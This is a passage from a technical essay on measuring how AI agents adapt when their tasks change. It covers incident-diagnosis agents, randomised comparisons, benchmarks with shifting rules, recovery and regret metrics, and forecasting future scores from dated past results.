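Luo and colleagues say that OpsAgent clearly benefited from learning during the deployment. They report two changes that a useful memory should produce: OpsAgent had needed several attempts on some complex incidents but later diagnosed such incidents on the first try, and it could diagnose some recurring types of failure that it had failed to diagnose before.

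An agent that never learns would show some of the same changes by chance. Suppose it has a 54% chance of diagnosing each complex incident, regardless of what happened before. Among incident types that occur twice, about 25% will go from failure to success and about 25% from success to failure. If OpsAgent is learning, improvements should outnumber declines. Checking this requires counts of both, which Luo and colleagues do not report.

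The accuracy score is also poorly suited to showing the faster diagnoses. OpsAgent could re-analyse a complex incident up to three times, and its score depends on the final report, so an incident that once took four attempts and now takes one counts as correct both times. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a final success rate of 54% would mean about 18% per attempt. The success rate on first attempts could therefore rise a lot with little change in the final score.

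The best evidence would come from running a frozen copy of the agent from the first day on the same incidents as the current version. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the researchers could still make it from saved measurements and logs. At Lenovo's average rate, the last week had about 416 complex incidents. The frozen copy could diagnose these, and an evaluator could compare its first answers with those the learning version gave at the time. With success rates near 50%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points or less. It would also help to separate repeats from incidents without a close match in memory, because an agent may improve only on repeats.

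Weekly accuracy for each type would be weaker evidence, since incidents of one type can become easier, but it would at least rule out a change in the shares of the two types as an explanation. The study gives accuracy by type only for the whole 53 days. It therefore shows that OpsAgent's learning method works on a benchmark and that the agent was useful at Lenovo, but not how much the agent improved there.

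*Diviner* (2026) describes another deployed diagnostic agent, with more safeguards around learning. The agent went through more than 100 update cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Engineers adopted a change only after it had passed a replay and a human had approved it. Quality was 20–40% higher for the updated skills, but a score for pointing engineers in a useful direction rose by only about 5% overall. The paper describes these gains as associated with the updates, which is appropriate because the incidents after an update may differ from those before it.

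### Running both versions in the same period

A company can learn which version is better from now on by randomly assigning each new incident to one of them. Like METR's coin toss, this gives both versions the same mix of incidents, apart from chance differences, even if nobody has defined the incident types. Commercial tools have begun to support this. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, now lets customers compare agent versions on real production traffic.

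Random assignment can still mislead if the share of traffic assigned to each version changes during the test. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca, Kohavi and colleagues, 2009) warned about this. In a simplified example from the Microsoft slides, a new version of a website had a higher conversion rate than the old one on both Friday (2.30% against 2.02%) and Saturday (1.20% against 1.00%), but a lower rate over the two days combined (1.22% against 1.68%). This happened because the new version's share of the traffic rose from 1% on Friday to 50% on Saturday, when both versions had lower conversion rates.

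Companies often start a new version on a small share of traffic to limit the damage if it fails, so this problem is likely with agents too. The solution is to compare the versions within each period when the traffic shares were constant, then average the differences, weighting each by the total traffic in its period. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) recommends this method, which standardises by period instead of by type of incident.

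The same article warns against automatically sending more traffic to whichever version seems to be ahead. In its simulated example, the new version suited frequent visitors, who tended to arrive early. The automatic system usually chose the new version, although the old one was better overall, and the system produced fewer sign-ups than a fixed split in 267 of 300 simulations. An agent that does well on incidents in a quiet first week could receive extra traffic in the same way.

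Where possible, the company can keep the versions balanced throughout. *Non-stationary A/B Tests* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes grouping arrivals into consecutive pairs and randomly sending one of each pair to each version. The company could pair consecutive incidents of the same type.

Lenovo could have run a trial like this in a little over five weeks. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 48% on complex incidents requires about 1,080 of them for each version, and Lenovo had about 59 a day.

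Evaluators can also compare diagnoses more precisely by having both versions analyse every incident but showing engineers only one report. Once the engineers have confirmed the cause, an evaluator can grade both reports. This works only for first attempts, because the version whose report is hidden receives no feedback on whether a repair based on that report would have failed.

In either design, each version needs its own memory, or the old version would benefit from what the new one learns. Even with separate memories, the versions can affect each other. If the new version's reports lead engineers to remove the cause of a recurring fault, the old version stops receiving that fault too, so the comparison doesn't measure that benefit. To measure effects on the workload, a company could assign whole systems to each version if the systems rarely share faults, but it would then have far fewer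 independent units to compare.

### Incidents at different companies

Comparing agents at different companies is even harder. OpsAgent's 84% and the 45% rate of exact diagnoses in *Diviner* come from different systems with different rules for which incidents count. *Diviner* states these rules for each question and doesn't treat results from different populations as directly comparable.

One agent's score can vary greatly between populations of incidents. On OpenRCA, OpsAgent diagnosed 30% of the telecom company's test incidents, 19% of the bank's and 10% of the online market's. Its scores at Lenovo were much higher, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the extra information in Lenovo's alerts. OpsAgent's success rate at Lenovo was 54% even on complex incidents, so a larger share of routine ones can't fully explain the difference.

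*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier to examine. It contains 950 public incident reports: 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Microsoft Azure and 81 from Google Workspace. Models receive a summary of each incident and have to explain its cause. One measure, BERTScore, estimates how close the model's explanation is in meaning to the engineers' explanation.

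| Model | Google Workspace | Azure | Google Cloud | Atlassian | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 79.6 |

GPT-4.1 scored higher than the much smaller Llama model at every provider. But someone who tested Llama on Google Workspace (81.2) and GPT-4.1 on GitHub (79.8) would rank Llama higher. Scores differ more between providers than between models, as in the comparison of agents A and B.

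GitHub's lower scores don't necessarily mean that its faults are harder to diagnose. The models' input could include a description of the incident's impact, which almost every Google report has and no GitHub report does. Azure's reports also lack it, but their scores are higher. The two people who labelled each report agreed less often about the causes for GitHub and Atlassian than for the other three. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can resemble the right answer and still name the wrong cause.

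Tran and colleagues considered nine providers for the benchmark but excluded three because most of their reports lacked detail, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports. From the others, they removed reports that gave neither a cause nor a repair. The benchmark therefore represents faults that a company explained in public. Many of Lenovo's routine incidents, such as full disks, would probably never lead to a public report.

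### Testing in time order

An agent with a memory needs to be tested on incidents in the order they happened. On each day of the test, the agent can use only lessons from incidents that engineers had already confirmed, and the evaluator scores its diagnoses before adding new lessons. Luo and colleagues split OpenRCA randomly, so OpsAgent may have learned from an incident that happened after the one in the test. If a fault causes several incidents over a few days, a random split can also put some in training and others in the test, where they are easier to diagnose than the fault's first incident would have been.

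*Incident Memory* (Agrawal and Babu, 2026) shows how much incident histories repeat. Its system groups past incidents by a fingerprint, which combines the measurement that triggered the alert, the direction and size of the change, and the time of the week. It then looks for sequences of actions that often resolved incidents in each group. The system extracted 39 playbooks from 16,176 incident records in a real company's log. These playbooks fully or partly matched the actions in 84.3% of 6,934 other records.

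This percentage measures whether people took similar steps, not whether the system would have resolved the incidents, so it isn't comparable with OpsAgent's similar score. Agrawal and Babu also give the size of the split but don't say whether they split the records by date. If they divided the records randomly, the system may have built playbooks partly from incidents later than those in the test, and its coverage of future incidents could be lower.

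Coverage also depends on how often each kind of incident has occurred. It reached 50% once a fingerprint had about ten examples and levelled off near 75%, while rare fingerprints had little or no coverage. A company that introduces many new services would therefore see lower coverage than one whose faults keep recurring, even with the same system. Fingerprints could help separate these effects, because the system computes them from the alert before anyone diagnoses the incident. An evaluator could use them as fixed incident types, although many would contain too few incidents to estimate a success rate reliably.

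Testing on incidents in chronological order also shows when old lessons stop working. Agrawal and Babu's system gives less weight to older facts, with half-lives from seven days for notes on a single incident to five years for the structure of a database. But if a change in the infrastructure makes a playbook less effective, the only sign is that fewer new incidents support it. A random split can hide this weakness because the training data include incidents from after the change. In a chronological test, the system would have to handle the first incidents after the change with its old playbook.

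## Benchmarks that change the rules on purpose

A rise in OpsAgent's score at Lenovo could have come from learning or from easier incidents, because nobody controlled when the incidents became easier or harder. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by changing the environment deliberately. Their designers choose when the change happens and how large it is, and can run the same agent again without the change.

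Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60% when a benchmark switches to new rules. The agent may still be following the old rules, or the new ones may be harder. The evaluator can find out which by starting a fresh copy of the agent on the new rules. If the copy also levels off at 60%, the new rules are harder. If it reaches 80%, the original agent has failed to adapt. This comparison is difficult on a live workload, where nobody knows exactly when the rules changed or which tasks the new ones affect.

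### Scoring before learning

When an agent learns during a benchmark, the evaluator should score each task before the agent learns from it, as in a chronological test of an incident agent. Researchers on data streams call this test-then-learn scoring prequential evaluation.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) used this scoring to compare ways of learning from experience. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was given 109 tasks from four environments, such as fixing bugs in one code library or repairing queries to one database. The agent attempted each task 16 times before learning anything from it, and its score was the share of attempts that succeeded. It could then practise on the same task, but the practice didn't count toward the score.

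A version of the agent that remembered nothing succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%, and updating the model's weights as well raised it to 51.6%. All versions faced the same tasks in the same order, so easier tasks can't explain the gains. But the environments stayed the same throughout, so the agent never had to unlearn anything.

### Recovery time and regret

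An average over the whole test can hide how an agent handles a change. In this example, two agents attempt ten blocks of 100 tasks, and the rules change after block 5.

| Agent | Blocks 1–5 | Block 6 | Block 7 | Block 8 | Block 9 | Block 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% each | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| B | 85% each | 35% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 66% |

Recovery time is how long an agent takes to return to a chosen fraction of its old success rate. If the fraction is 90%, agent A has to reach 63%, which it does in the third block after the change. Agent B has to reach 76.5% and never does. A company would do better with A if its rules change often and with B if they rarely change.

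Recovery time compares each agent with its own past performance, so a weak agent has an easier target. It also doesn't account for the new rules being harder. Suppose the best possible policy succeeds on 90% of tasks under the old rules and 80% under the new ones. Even this policy would never count as recovered, because it would need to succeed on 81%.

Regret allows for harder rules by comparing the agent with the best policy for each period:

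R = Σₖ (V*ₖ − Vₖ)

Here Vₖ is the agent's score in period k, and V*ₖ is the score of the best policy under that period's rules. Before the change, A completes 100 fewer tasks than the best policy and B completes 25 fewer. After the change, A completes 90 fewer and B completes 165 fewer. Both agents have a total regret of 190 tasks, since agents with equal averages on the same tasks always have equal total regret. The evaluator has to report regret before and after the change separately to show how the agents differ.

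In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) prove a limit on regret for an idealised agent that relies mainly on recent experience. Over K episodes in which the environment changes by a total amount V, its regret grows no faster than about K^(2/3) × (V + 1)^(1/3). If V stays fixed, running a thousand times as many episodes raises the limit on total regret about a hundredfold, so the limit on average regret per episode falls to about a tenth. The proof applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states. Regret is measured against the best policy, which nobody knows on real websites, so the researchers count failed tasks there instead.

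One benchmark has 355 tasks on three web systems, and each task keeps the same goal and grading when the website changes. The agents, which reuse skills they learned earlier, succeeded on 41.0% of tasks without added disturbances. This fell to 35.2% when the layout and page code changed, and to 18.7% when pop-ups blocked their clicks. The researchers checked that each task could still be completed in every condition. But pop-ups can make a task harder even for an agent with no old skills to unlearn, so the 22-point fall combines added difficulty with a failure to adapt.

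### A hidden rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two better, because its tasks need the same kind of reasoning before and after the change. It tests agents in 256 episodes across finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each case, the agent sees eight numbers and chooses one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule uses only three of the numbers to determine which action earns the highest reward. The rule may add the three numbers up, require all of them to meet a condition, require at least one to do so, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four kinds of rule but not which one applies.

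An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see the reward for every action. Probing is optional and carries no penalty. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. A new number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses. In a production-planning episode, for example, rising output on an assembly line was at first a reason to intervene less and later a reason to intervene more.

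The benchmark shows the agent its payoffs after each batch, then deletes the cases and the agent's choices from its record. A run of low payoffs can therefore reveal that something has changed, but the agent has to probe to find out what.

Wang and colleagues score the agents by calibrated accuracy. They rescale the payoffs in each case so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. If p is the agent's average and b is the average for random choices, the score is

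(p − b) / (1 − b)

Random choices score 0% on average and perfect ones score 100%. Subtracting an agent's score from 100% gives its regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9%, for instance, so its regret was 38% of the regret from random choices.

Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark in the default setting described above and in three others. In the stationary setting, the rule never changes. In the evidence-given setting, the agent keeps a record of the cases it has answered. In the forced-probing setting, the agent has to probe before every batch.

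| Model | Default | Stationary | Evidence given | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 14.3% |
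| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |

Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 5.3 points (p = 0.016) across the seven models other than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ran only in the default setting. The gain was largest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 14.7 points, and close to zero for the two weakest models, which had learned too little of the first rule to lose much. DeepSeek led GPT-6 Sol by 5 points when the rule stayed fixed but trailed it by 9 when the rule changed.

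GPT-6 Sol made an average of 99 distinct probes when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. The extra probing may have made up for much of the loss, so its small gain doesn't mean that the change had little effect on how it worked. The stationary comparison measures the total effect of the change, including any extra effort the agent makes in response.

Keeping the old cases visible raised the average by 10.3 points (p = 0.031), so collecting evidence was a larger obstacle than the rule change for most models. The exception was Qwen3.8 27B, whose score fell by 4 points, probably because it relied on evidence from the old rule. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 and almost never repeated an old one to check whether the payoffs had changed.

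Forced probing increased the average number of distinct probes from 43 to 63, but the average score fell by 1.4 points, a change small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues infer that the choice of probes matters more than their number, although they didn't measure the quality of the probes directly.

The timing of the drop in accuracy is further evidence that the models failed to adapt. For the six models that had clearly learned something, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the rule changed. In the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier accuracy. The new rule could be harder than the old one, and no setting tests this by starting an agent on the new rule. But both rules belong to the same family and use the same number of inputs, and the designers checked that each of the four actions was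 still best in a reasonable share of cases. A harder rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

In 36% of episodes, the agents gave the same description of the rule at the end as they had before the change. They correctly reported 34% of the changes to the set of numbers that mattered, but only 11% of the reversals. In the production-planning episode, GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in the output trend. The results showed that the trend's effect had reversed, but the model still reported the old direction at the end.

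### Recovery can change the ranking

Measuring recovery can help in choosing between agents because it may rank them differently from average accuracy. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two rankings for methods of managing an agent's memory. Among methods that find memories by matching words, the rank correlation between long-run accuracy and recovery after an interruption was −0.30 on the memory benchmark LoCoMo and 0.02 on a second benchmark, HaluMem-Long.

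When only a few methods are ranked, say five, a correlation of −0.30 is weak evidence of a real reversal because it can easily arise by chance. Zhang also reports that agreement between rankings fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and the 95% interval for this fall, 0.12 to 0.37, excludes zero. The results therefore support measuring recovery separately, but not a general rule that accurate methods recover badly. *AgentChangeBench* found that models differed widely in recovery when customers changed their goals during a conversation. On airline bookings, GPT-4o recovered in 92.2% of cases and Gemini in 48.6%.

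The source of the change also matters, because an agent can learn a user's new preferences but can't repair a broken device. *DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) simulates a smart home that suggests actions such as turning on a light or unlocking the door for a delivery. The agent can carry out the suggestion, ask the resident, wait or do nothing. It succeeds if it carries out an action the resident wants and the device works, or if it avoids an unwanted action. In one test, the resident becomes less tolerant of automation and more concerned about privacy. In another, the devices become slower and less reliable. The table gives success rates before and after each change.

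| Policy | Changed preferences | Less reliable devices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 65% → 36% | 59% → 54% |
| Preferences learned once, then frozen | 69% → 26% | 58% → 48% |
| Preferences updated continuously | 80% → 80% | 78% → 57% |
| True preferences known | 55% → 43% | 51% → 26% |

Continuous updating restored success after the resident's preferences changed but not after the devices became unreliable. These results are averages over simulated runs with standard deviations of up to 31 points, so small differences are unreliable.

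The policy that knew the resident's true preferences did worse than the one that had to learn them, which seems odd. It knew how tolerant the resident was in general, but each approval also had a random element. A policy could find out the answer by asking, and the updating policy asked about more than three-quarters of the suggestions, while the informed policy asked about fewer than half, or none. Knowing the true preferences therefore didn't make the informed policy the best possible one, and an evaluator who used it as the baseline for regret would get negative regret for the updating policy.

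The recovery times are even less reliable. After the change in preferences, the informed policy took an average of 38 hours to return to 90% of its old success rate, and the updating policy took 83 hours. But the informed policy had a much lower target, and each standard deviation was larger than its average. Xu and colleagues warn that recovery time also depends on the chosen threshold and on how many results the evaluator averages at once.

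### Invented changes and real ones

Designers can control an invented change, but it may not resemble the changes that agents encounter in real use. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied real changes in servers that offer tools to language models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They checked a collection of hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

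Old versions of servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues had a language model create new ones by editing the code of 123 servers. It made 11 kinds of edits, such as adding a tool, removing an input or rewriting a description. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original tools and with edited ones, and another language model graded the attempts from 1 to 10. The researchers also ran a smaller test of 86 tasks with 50 older versions of real servers. The table shows the results for three models used in both tests.

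| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of edits | Current real versions | Older real versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

The invented changes lowered these scores by 5% to 14%, and the real ones by 4% to 12%. Liu and colleagues take the similarity as confirmation that real changes cause the same problems. However, the test with real servers went from newer versions to older ones. Liu and colleagues also found that servers tend to gain tools and longer descriptions over time, so the older versions should have been simpler, yet scores fell on them too.

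The way the tasks were selected could also explain both drops in score. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for one version of the tools and kept only those that agents could complete with it, so switching to any other version, older or newer, would tend to lower the scores. A fairer test would include tasks written for each version and confirm that every task can be completed with either one.

The main test also doesn't measure whether agents can abandon old habits. An agent starts each task with descriptions of the current tools and no memory of earlier versions. A lower score therefore shows mainly that the edited tools are harder to use for these tasks, which is a difficulty shift. For example, an agent asked to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai searched by city with the original tools and found them all. A new description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes, so it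 searched between only two stations and missed many trains.

Liu and colleagues also compared the code changes directly, using models that convert code into lists of numbers. With two models built for code, the similarity between invented and real edits was 0.52 and 0.53, compared with 0.46 and 0.45 for successive real updates of a server and 0.32 and 0.30 for random pairs of updates. With a general text model, the invented edits were less similar to real ones (0.63) than real ones were to each other (0.71). The invented edits therefore look realistic individually.

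The mix of edits also matters, because some lower the score more than others. Adding a tool lowered it by about 0.96 points and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, while replacing a tool raised it by 0.10. An evaluator could weight these effects by how often each change occurs in real servers, much as standardisation weights types of incident. But the benchmark lacks some of the most disruptive changes. Its edits preserve the original tools' capabilities, whereas many real tools disappeared. It also excludes servers that require an access key, which usually change more often, according to Liu and colleagues.

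### Separating slow adaptation from harder data

Some real changes are recorded well enough to separate adaptation from difficulty afterwards. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, do this by retraining a model on each period. Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t. Their basic measure is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The denominator is the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on the later period. If the data have become harder, both accuracies fall and the ratio can stay close to 1. If the old model is out of date, only the numerator falls. Ratios above 1 count as 1.

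The temporal adaptation score applies this idea to several future periods by dividing the old model's average accuracy by that of the retrained models. Iovine and colleagues give an example in which models classify students in American school portraits as male or female. A model trained around 1970 had 99% accuracy on its own period but 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that retrained models would have reached roughly 86%. About 13 points of the 22-point gap therefore came from harder photographs and about 9 from the model being out of date.

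The stability horizon is the longest gap between training and testing at which g is above a chosen threshold. On satellite images, with a threshold of 0.6, a model that the researchers updated with each new year of data had an average horizon of 5.1 years. A model with almost the same accuracy in its own period (32.8% against 32.5%) had a horizon of 2.9 years. An evaluator should check the years in between because, under this definition, a model can fall below the threshold and later rise above it.

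The drift horizon is the time until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a limit, much like a CUSUM alarm. Despite its purpose, it doesn't separate adaptation from difficulty, because it compares the model's accuracy with its original accuracy instead of a retrained model's. Harder data alone can push the total past the limit, and so can an improvement in accuracy. For eight of the ten training years, the updated model's accumulated changes stayed within the limit throughout the six years of testing. Iovine and colleagues recorded each of these horizons as seven years, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the test.

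The ratio can also make a poor learning method look good, because it compares the method with itself. On the portraits, two methods had the same adaptation score of 96.2%, but one was 92.4% accurate on later years and the other 87.2%. An evaluation therefore needs to report accuracy as well as the ratio. To use the ratio for an agent, the evaluator could give fresh copies a set amount of practice in each period. Suppose an agent falls from 80% to 50% after a change, while a fresh copy reaches 60%. The ratio is 50/60, or 83%. Of the 30 points lost, 20 come from harder tasks and 10 from slow adaptation.

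### Agents that expect the change

A planned change may no longer surprise an agent once its developers know the plan. In AdaExploreBench, the rule always changes after batch 5, 6 or 7, except in the stationary setting. An agent that has learned this could concentrate its effort on those three points. The chance of a change is about one in three after batch 5. If the rule hasn't changed by then, the chance is about one in two after batch 6, and if it still hasn't changed, it will after batch 7. The agent could also learn that exactly one number enters the rule, one leaves and one reverses. Wang and colleagues provide 1,000 training episodes from the same generator, so a developer could train an agent to use these patterns without improving its ability to handle other changes.

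The published results show little sign that the models knew when the rule would change. All seven models tested with both a fixed and a changing rule made fewer distinct probes when the rule stayed fixed, so at least part of their probing was a response to the change. In over a third of episodes, models also gave the same description of the rule before and after the change, which would be unlikely if they knew the schedule. However, their instructions did include a warning that the rule may or may not change and that an unusually bad batch could be a sign of a change. An agent without this warning might do worse.

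Expecting change is reasonable, since more than half of the original tools in Liu and colleagues' study eventually changed or disappeared. It becomes a problem when what the agent expects is true only of the benchmark. Designers can prevent agents from learning the timing by giving the rule the same chance of changing after every batch. With a chance of one in 12 after each of the first 11 batches, about 38% of episodes would have no change and some would have several. An agent that always searched for a new rule after batch 7 would then often waste its probes. If the benchmark also penalized probes, since checks in real work usually take time or money, this habit would lower the agent's score.

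Even when changes come at random times, agents can learn what kind of change to expect. To prevent this, the designers could use some kinds of change only in the final test, such as a switch from a rule that adds up the numbers to one that checks them in order of priority. Wang and colleagues leave such switches between families of rules for future work. If an agent trained on the published episodes recovered quickly from familiar changes but not from these, it would have learned the benchmark's pattern rather than a general way to adapt.

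## Predicting the next score from dated past scores

Unlike a benchmark designer, a company that uses an agent can't decide when its tasks change. It usually wants to know how well the agent will do next month, but it only has scores from earlier months. The usual practice is to average all the earlier results together. If the tasks have drifted, that average partly reflects work the agent no longer receives.

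In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 collections of dated tasks and tested how well each model's scores from earlier periods predicted its score in a later period. The models never changed, so any change in a score came from the tasks.

### How quickly scores go out of date

The 19 entries come from 13 models in four families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Six of the models have a second entry, for a version that reasons at length before answering. The tasks include classifying patents, answering questions about news or medical research, rating the severity of software flaws, and deciding whether a court case cites an earlier one. Each task has a date, such as the day the patent was granted, and the dates range from 1999 to 2025.

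Newer tasks weren't always harder. In a separate test, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on newer tasks than on older ones when matching citations to scientific papers, but better when answering questions about the news. An evaluator therefore can't correct an old score by assuming that tasks get harder with time.

But in both cases, a recent score predicted the next one better than an old score did. When Thomas and colleagues used a score from one to eight years earlier as the forecast, the error grew with each added year. With monthly scores, it grew steadily as the score's age rose from 1 to 48 months. The largest errors grew most, with the 90th percentile rising by 2.5 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the benchmark of dated programming problems, the average error rose from 8.2 points for a month-old score to 18.7 points for a year-old one.

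One likely reason is that text changes gradually. The researchers trained small language models on web text from single years and tested them on text from other years. The models made more errors than a model trained on text from the test year, and this extra error grew with the number of years between the training and test text. It was larger when the test text was the newer of the two.

Evaluations lose predictive value faster in some fields than in others. The researchers also trained models on either all the earlier web text or only the last five years of it, and used past evaluations to predict which would do better the next year. Predictions from the latest evaluation were right 97% of the time. Predictions from five-year-old evaluations were right only 51% of the time on general web text, no better than chance, but on medical and scientific papers they were about as reliable as those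 from recent evaluations.

### Persistence, smoothing and trends

The simplest alternative to pooling is the persistence forecast, which predicts that the next score will equal the latest one. Exponential smoothing is a compromise between the two. If Sₜ is the latest score and Fₜ was the forecast for it, the next forecast is

Fₜ₊₁ = αSₜ + (1 − α)Fₜ

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the latest score has half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. With α at 1, the formula becomes the persistence forecast. Thomas and colleagues also tried fitting a straight line to the earlier scores, and Chronos-2, a neural network that forecasts many kinds of time series. The table gives some of their average errors, in percentage points.

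| Forecast | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Compared with predicting the average of all earlier periods, persistence reduced the average error by about a third on yearly scores, a fifth on monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. For yearly scores, Chronos-2 was hardly better than persistence. For monthly scores, its error was 23% lower than that of persistence, but exponential smoothing, which needs only a spreadsheet, did almost as well.

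Smoothing probably helps more with monthly scores because they come from fewer tasks and so vary more by chance. The straight line predicted yearly scores poorly, which suggests that a rise or fall over several years is a weak guide to the next year's change.

The errors on LiveCodeBench are much larger, partly because it has only about 44 problems a month (1,055 over 24 months). For a model that solves half of them, chance alone would make two months' scores differ by about 8 points on average, which is close to the persistence forecast's error. Without more problems per month, even a much better forecasting method might not reduce the error much.

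On LiveCodeBench, persistence still reduced the error by 39% when the researchers used only months after each model's training cutoff. The average reduction was 36.6% when they limited each month to 32 problems and left out the last month, which was unusually small.

All 19 models answered the same tasks, so a change in one collection affects all their scores together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 19 independent results. The yearly results rest on 12 separate histories, and the monthly results on 10, because two collections lacked usable monthly dates. These results are good evidence against pooling old and new scores, but weak evidence for choosing Chronos-2 over simple smoothing on a workload unlike any of these collections.

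### Better forecasts and worse choices

Companies often want a forecast to help them choose a model. Thomas and colleagues formed every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models, chose the model with the highest forecast from each, and checked whether it did best in the next period. With yearly scores, choosing by either persistence or Chronos-2 found the best model more often than choosing by the pooled average, and roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best.

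Choosing the model with the highest pooled average worked worst on a test of sorting scientific papers by subject. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average in all 11 years tested, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B was the best model in ten of them. Llama had led in the early years, and those scores kept its average higher long after Qwen overtook it.

With monthly scores, choosing models by their persistence forecasts led to worse choices than using the pooled average, even though the persistence forecasts were a fifth more accurate. An invented example with two models shows how this can happen.

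| | Model X | Model Y | Average error | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 70% | 67% | 9 points | X |
| Last month's score | 60% | 61% | 2 points | Y |
| Next month's actual score | 61% | 58% | | |

The tasks have become harder, so the pooled average is 9 points too high for both models. It still ranks them correctly because the error is the same for both. Last month's scores are much more accurate, but Y scored slightly higher by chance, so an evaluator who relies on them chooses the worse model.

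To measure this effect, the researchers split each forecast error into two parts:

eₘ = ē + dₘ

Here eₘ is the error for model m, ē is the average error for all 19 models on the same tasks in the same period, and dₘ is what remains. Only dₘ can affect the ranking. In the example, the pooled average has a shared error of 9 points and no other error. The errors from last month's scores are −1 and +3, so the shared error is 1 and the remaining errors are −2 and +2.

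| | Reduction in total error | Reduction after removing the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, yearly | 35.1% | 25.5% |
| Chronos-2, yearly | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Persistence, monthly | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2, monthly | 38.2% | 23.3% |

On monthly scores, persistence improved predictions mostly by reducing errors that all the models shared. Its advantage on the remaining errors was 3.3%, but a small average improvement doesn't guarantee better choices, because an error changes the choice only when it reverses the order of the leading models. Chronos-2 kept most of its advantage on the remaining errors, and it did improve the monthly choices.

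The best forecast depends on the decision. A company that needs 75% accuracy before it will use any agent has to predict the agents' actual scores, including the effect of anything that affects all agents alike. A company that has already decided to use one of two agents needs only the difference between their scores, which it can forecast directly from their results on the same tasks. If that difference has changed more slowly than the scores, the company may be able to use a longer history.

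### Rankings when new agents arrive

Another study, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), found that rankings were easier to predict than scores when new agents joined a benchmark. The study tested whether an evaluator could save money by ranking new agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks. Its largest dataset came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard had 50 agents at launch in October 2025, and gained 51 more agents and 17 new kinds of harness over the next three and a half months.

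For each new agent, Ndzomga used the earlier agents' results to select tasks with a success rate between 30% and 70%. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails are of little use for comparing agents. When applied to all the data, this rule keeps 39 of the 89 tasks. Ndzomga then used the new agent's results on the selected tasks to predict its place in the full ranking.

As new agents arrived, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.921. The paper also reports 0.975 for this method on Terminal-Bench and doesn't explain the difference, but both correlations are high.

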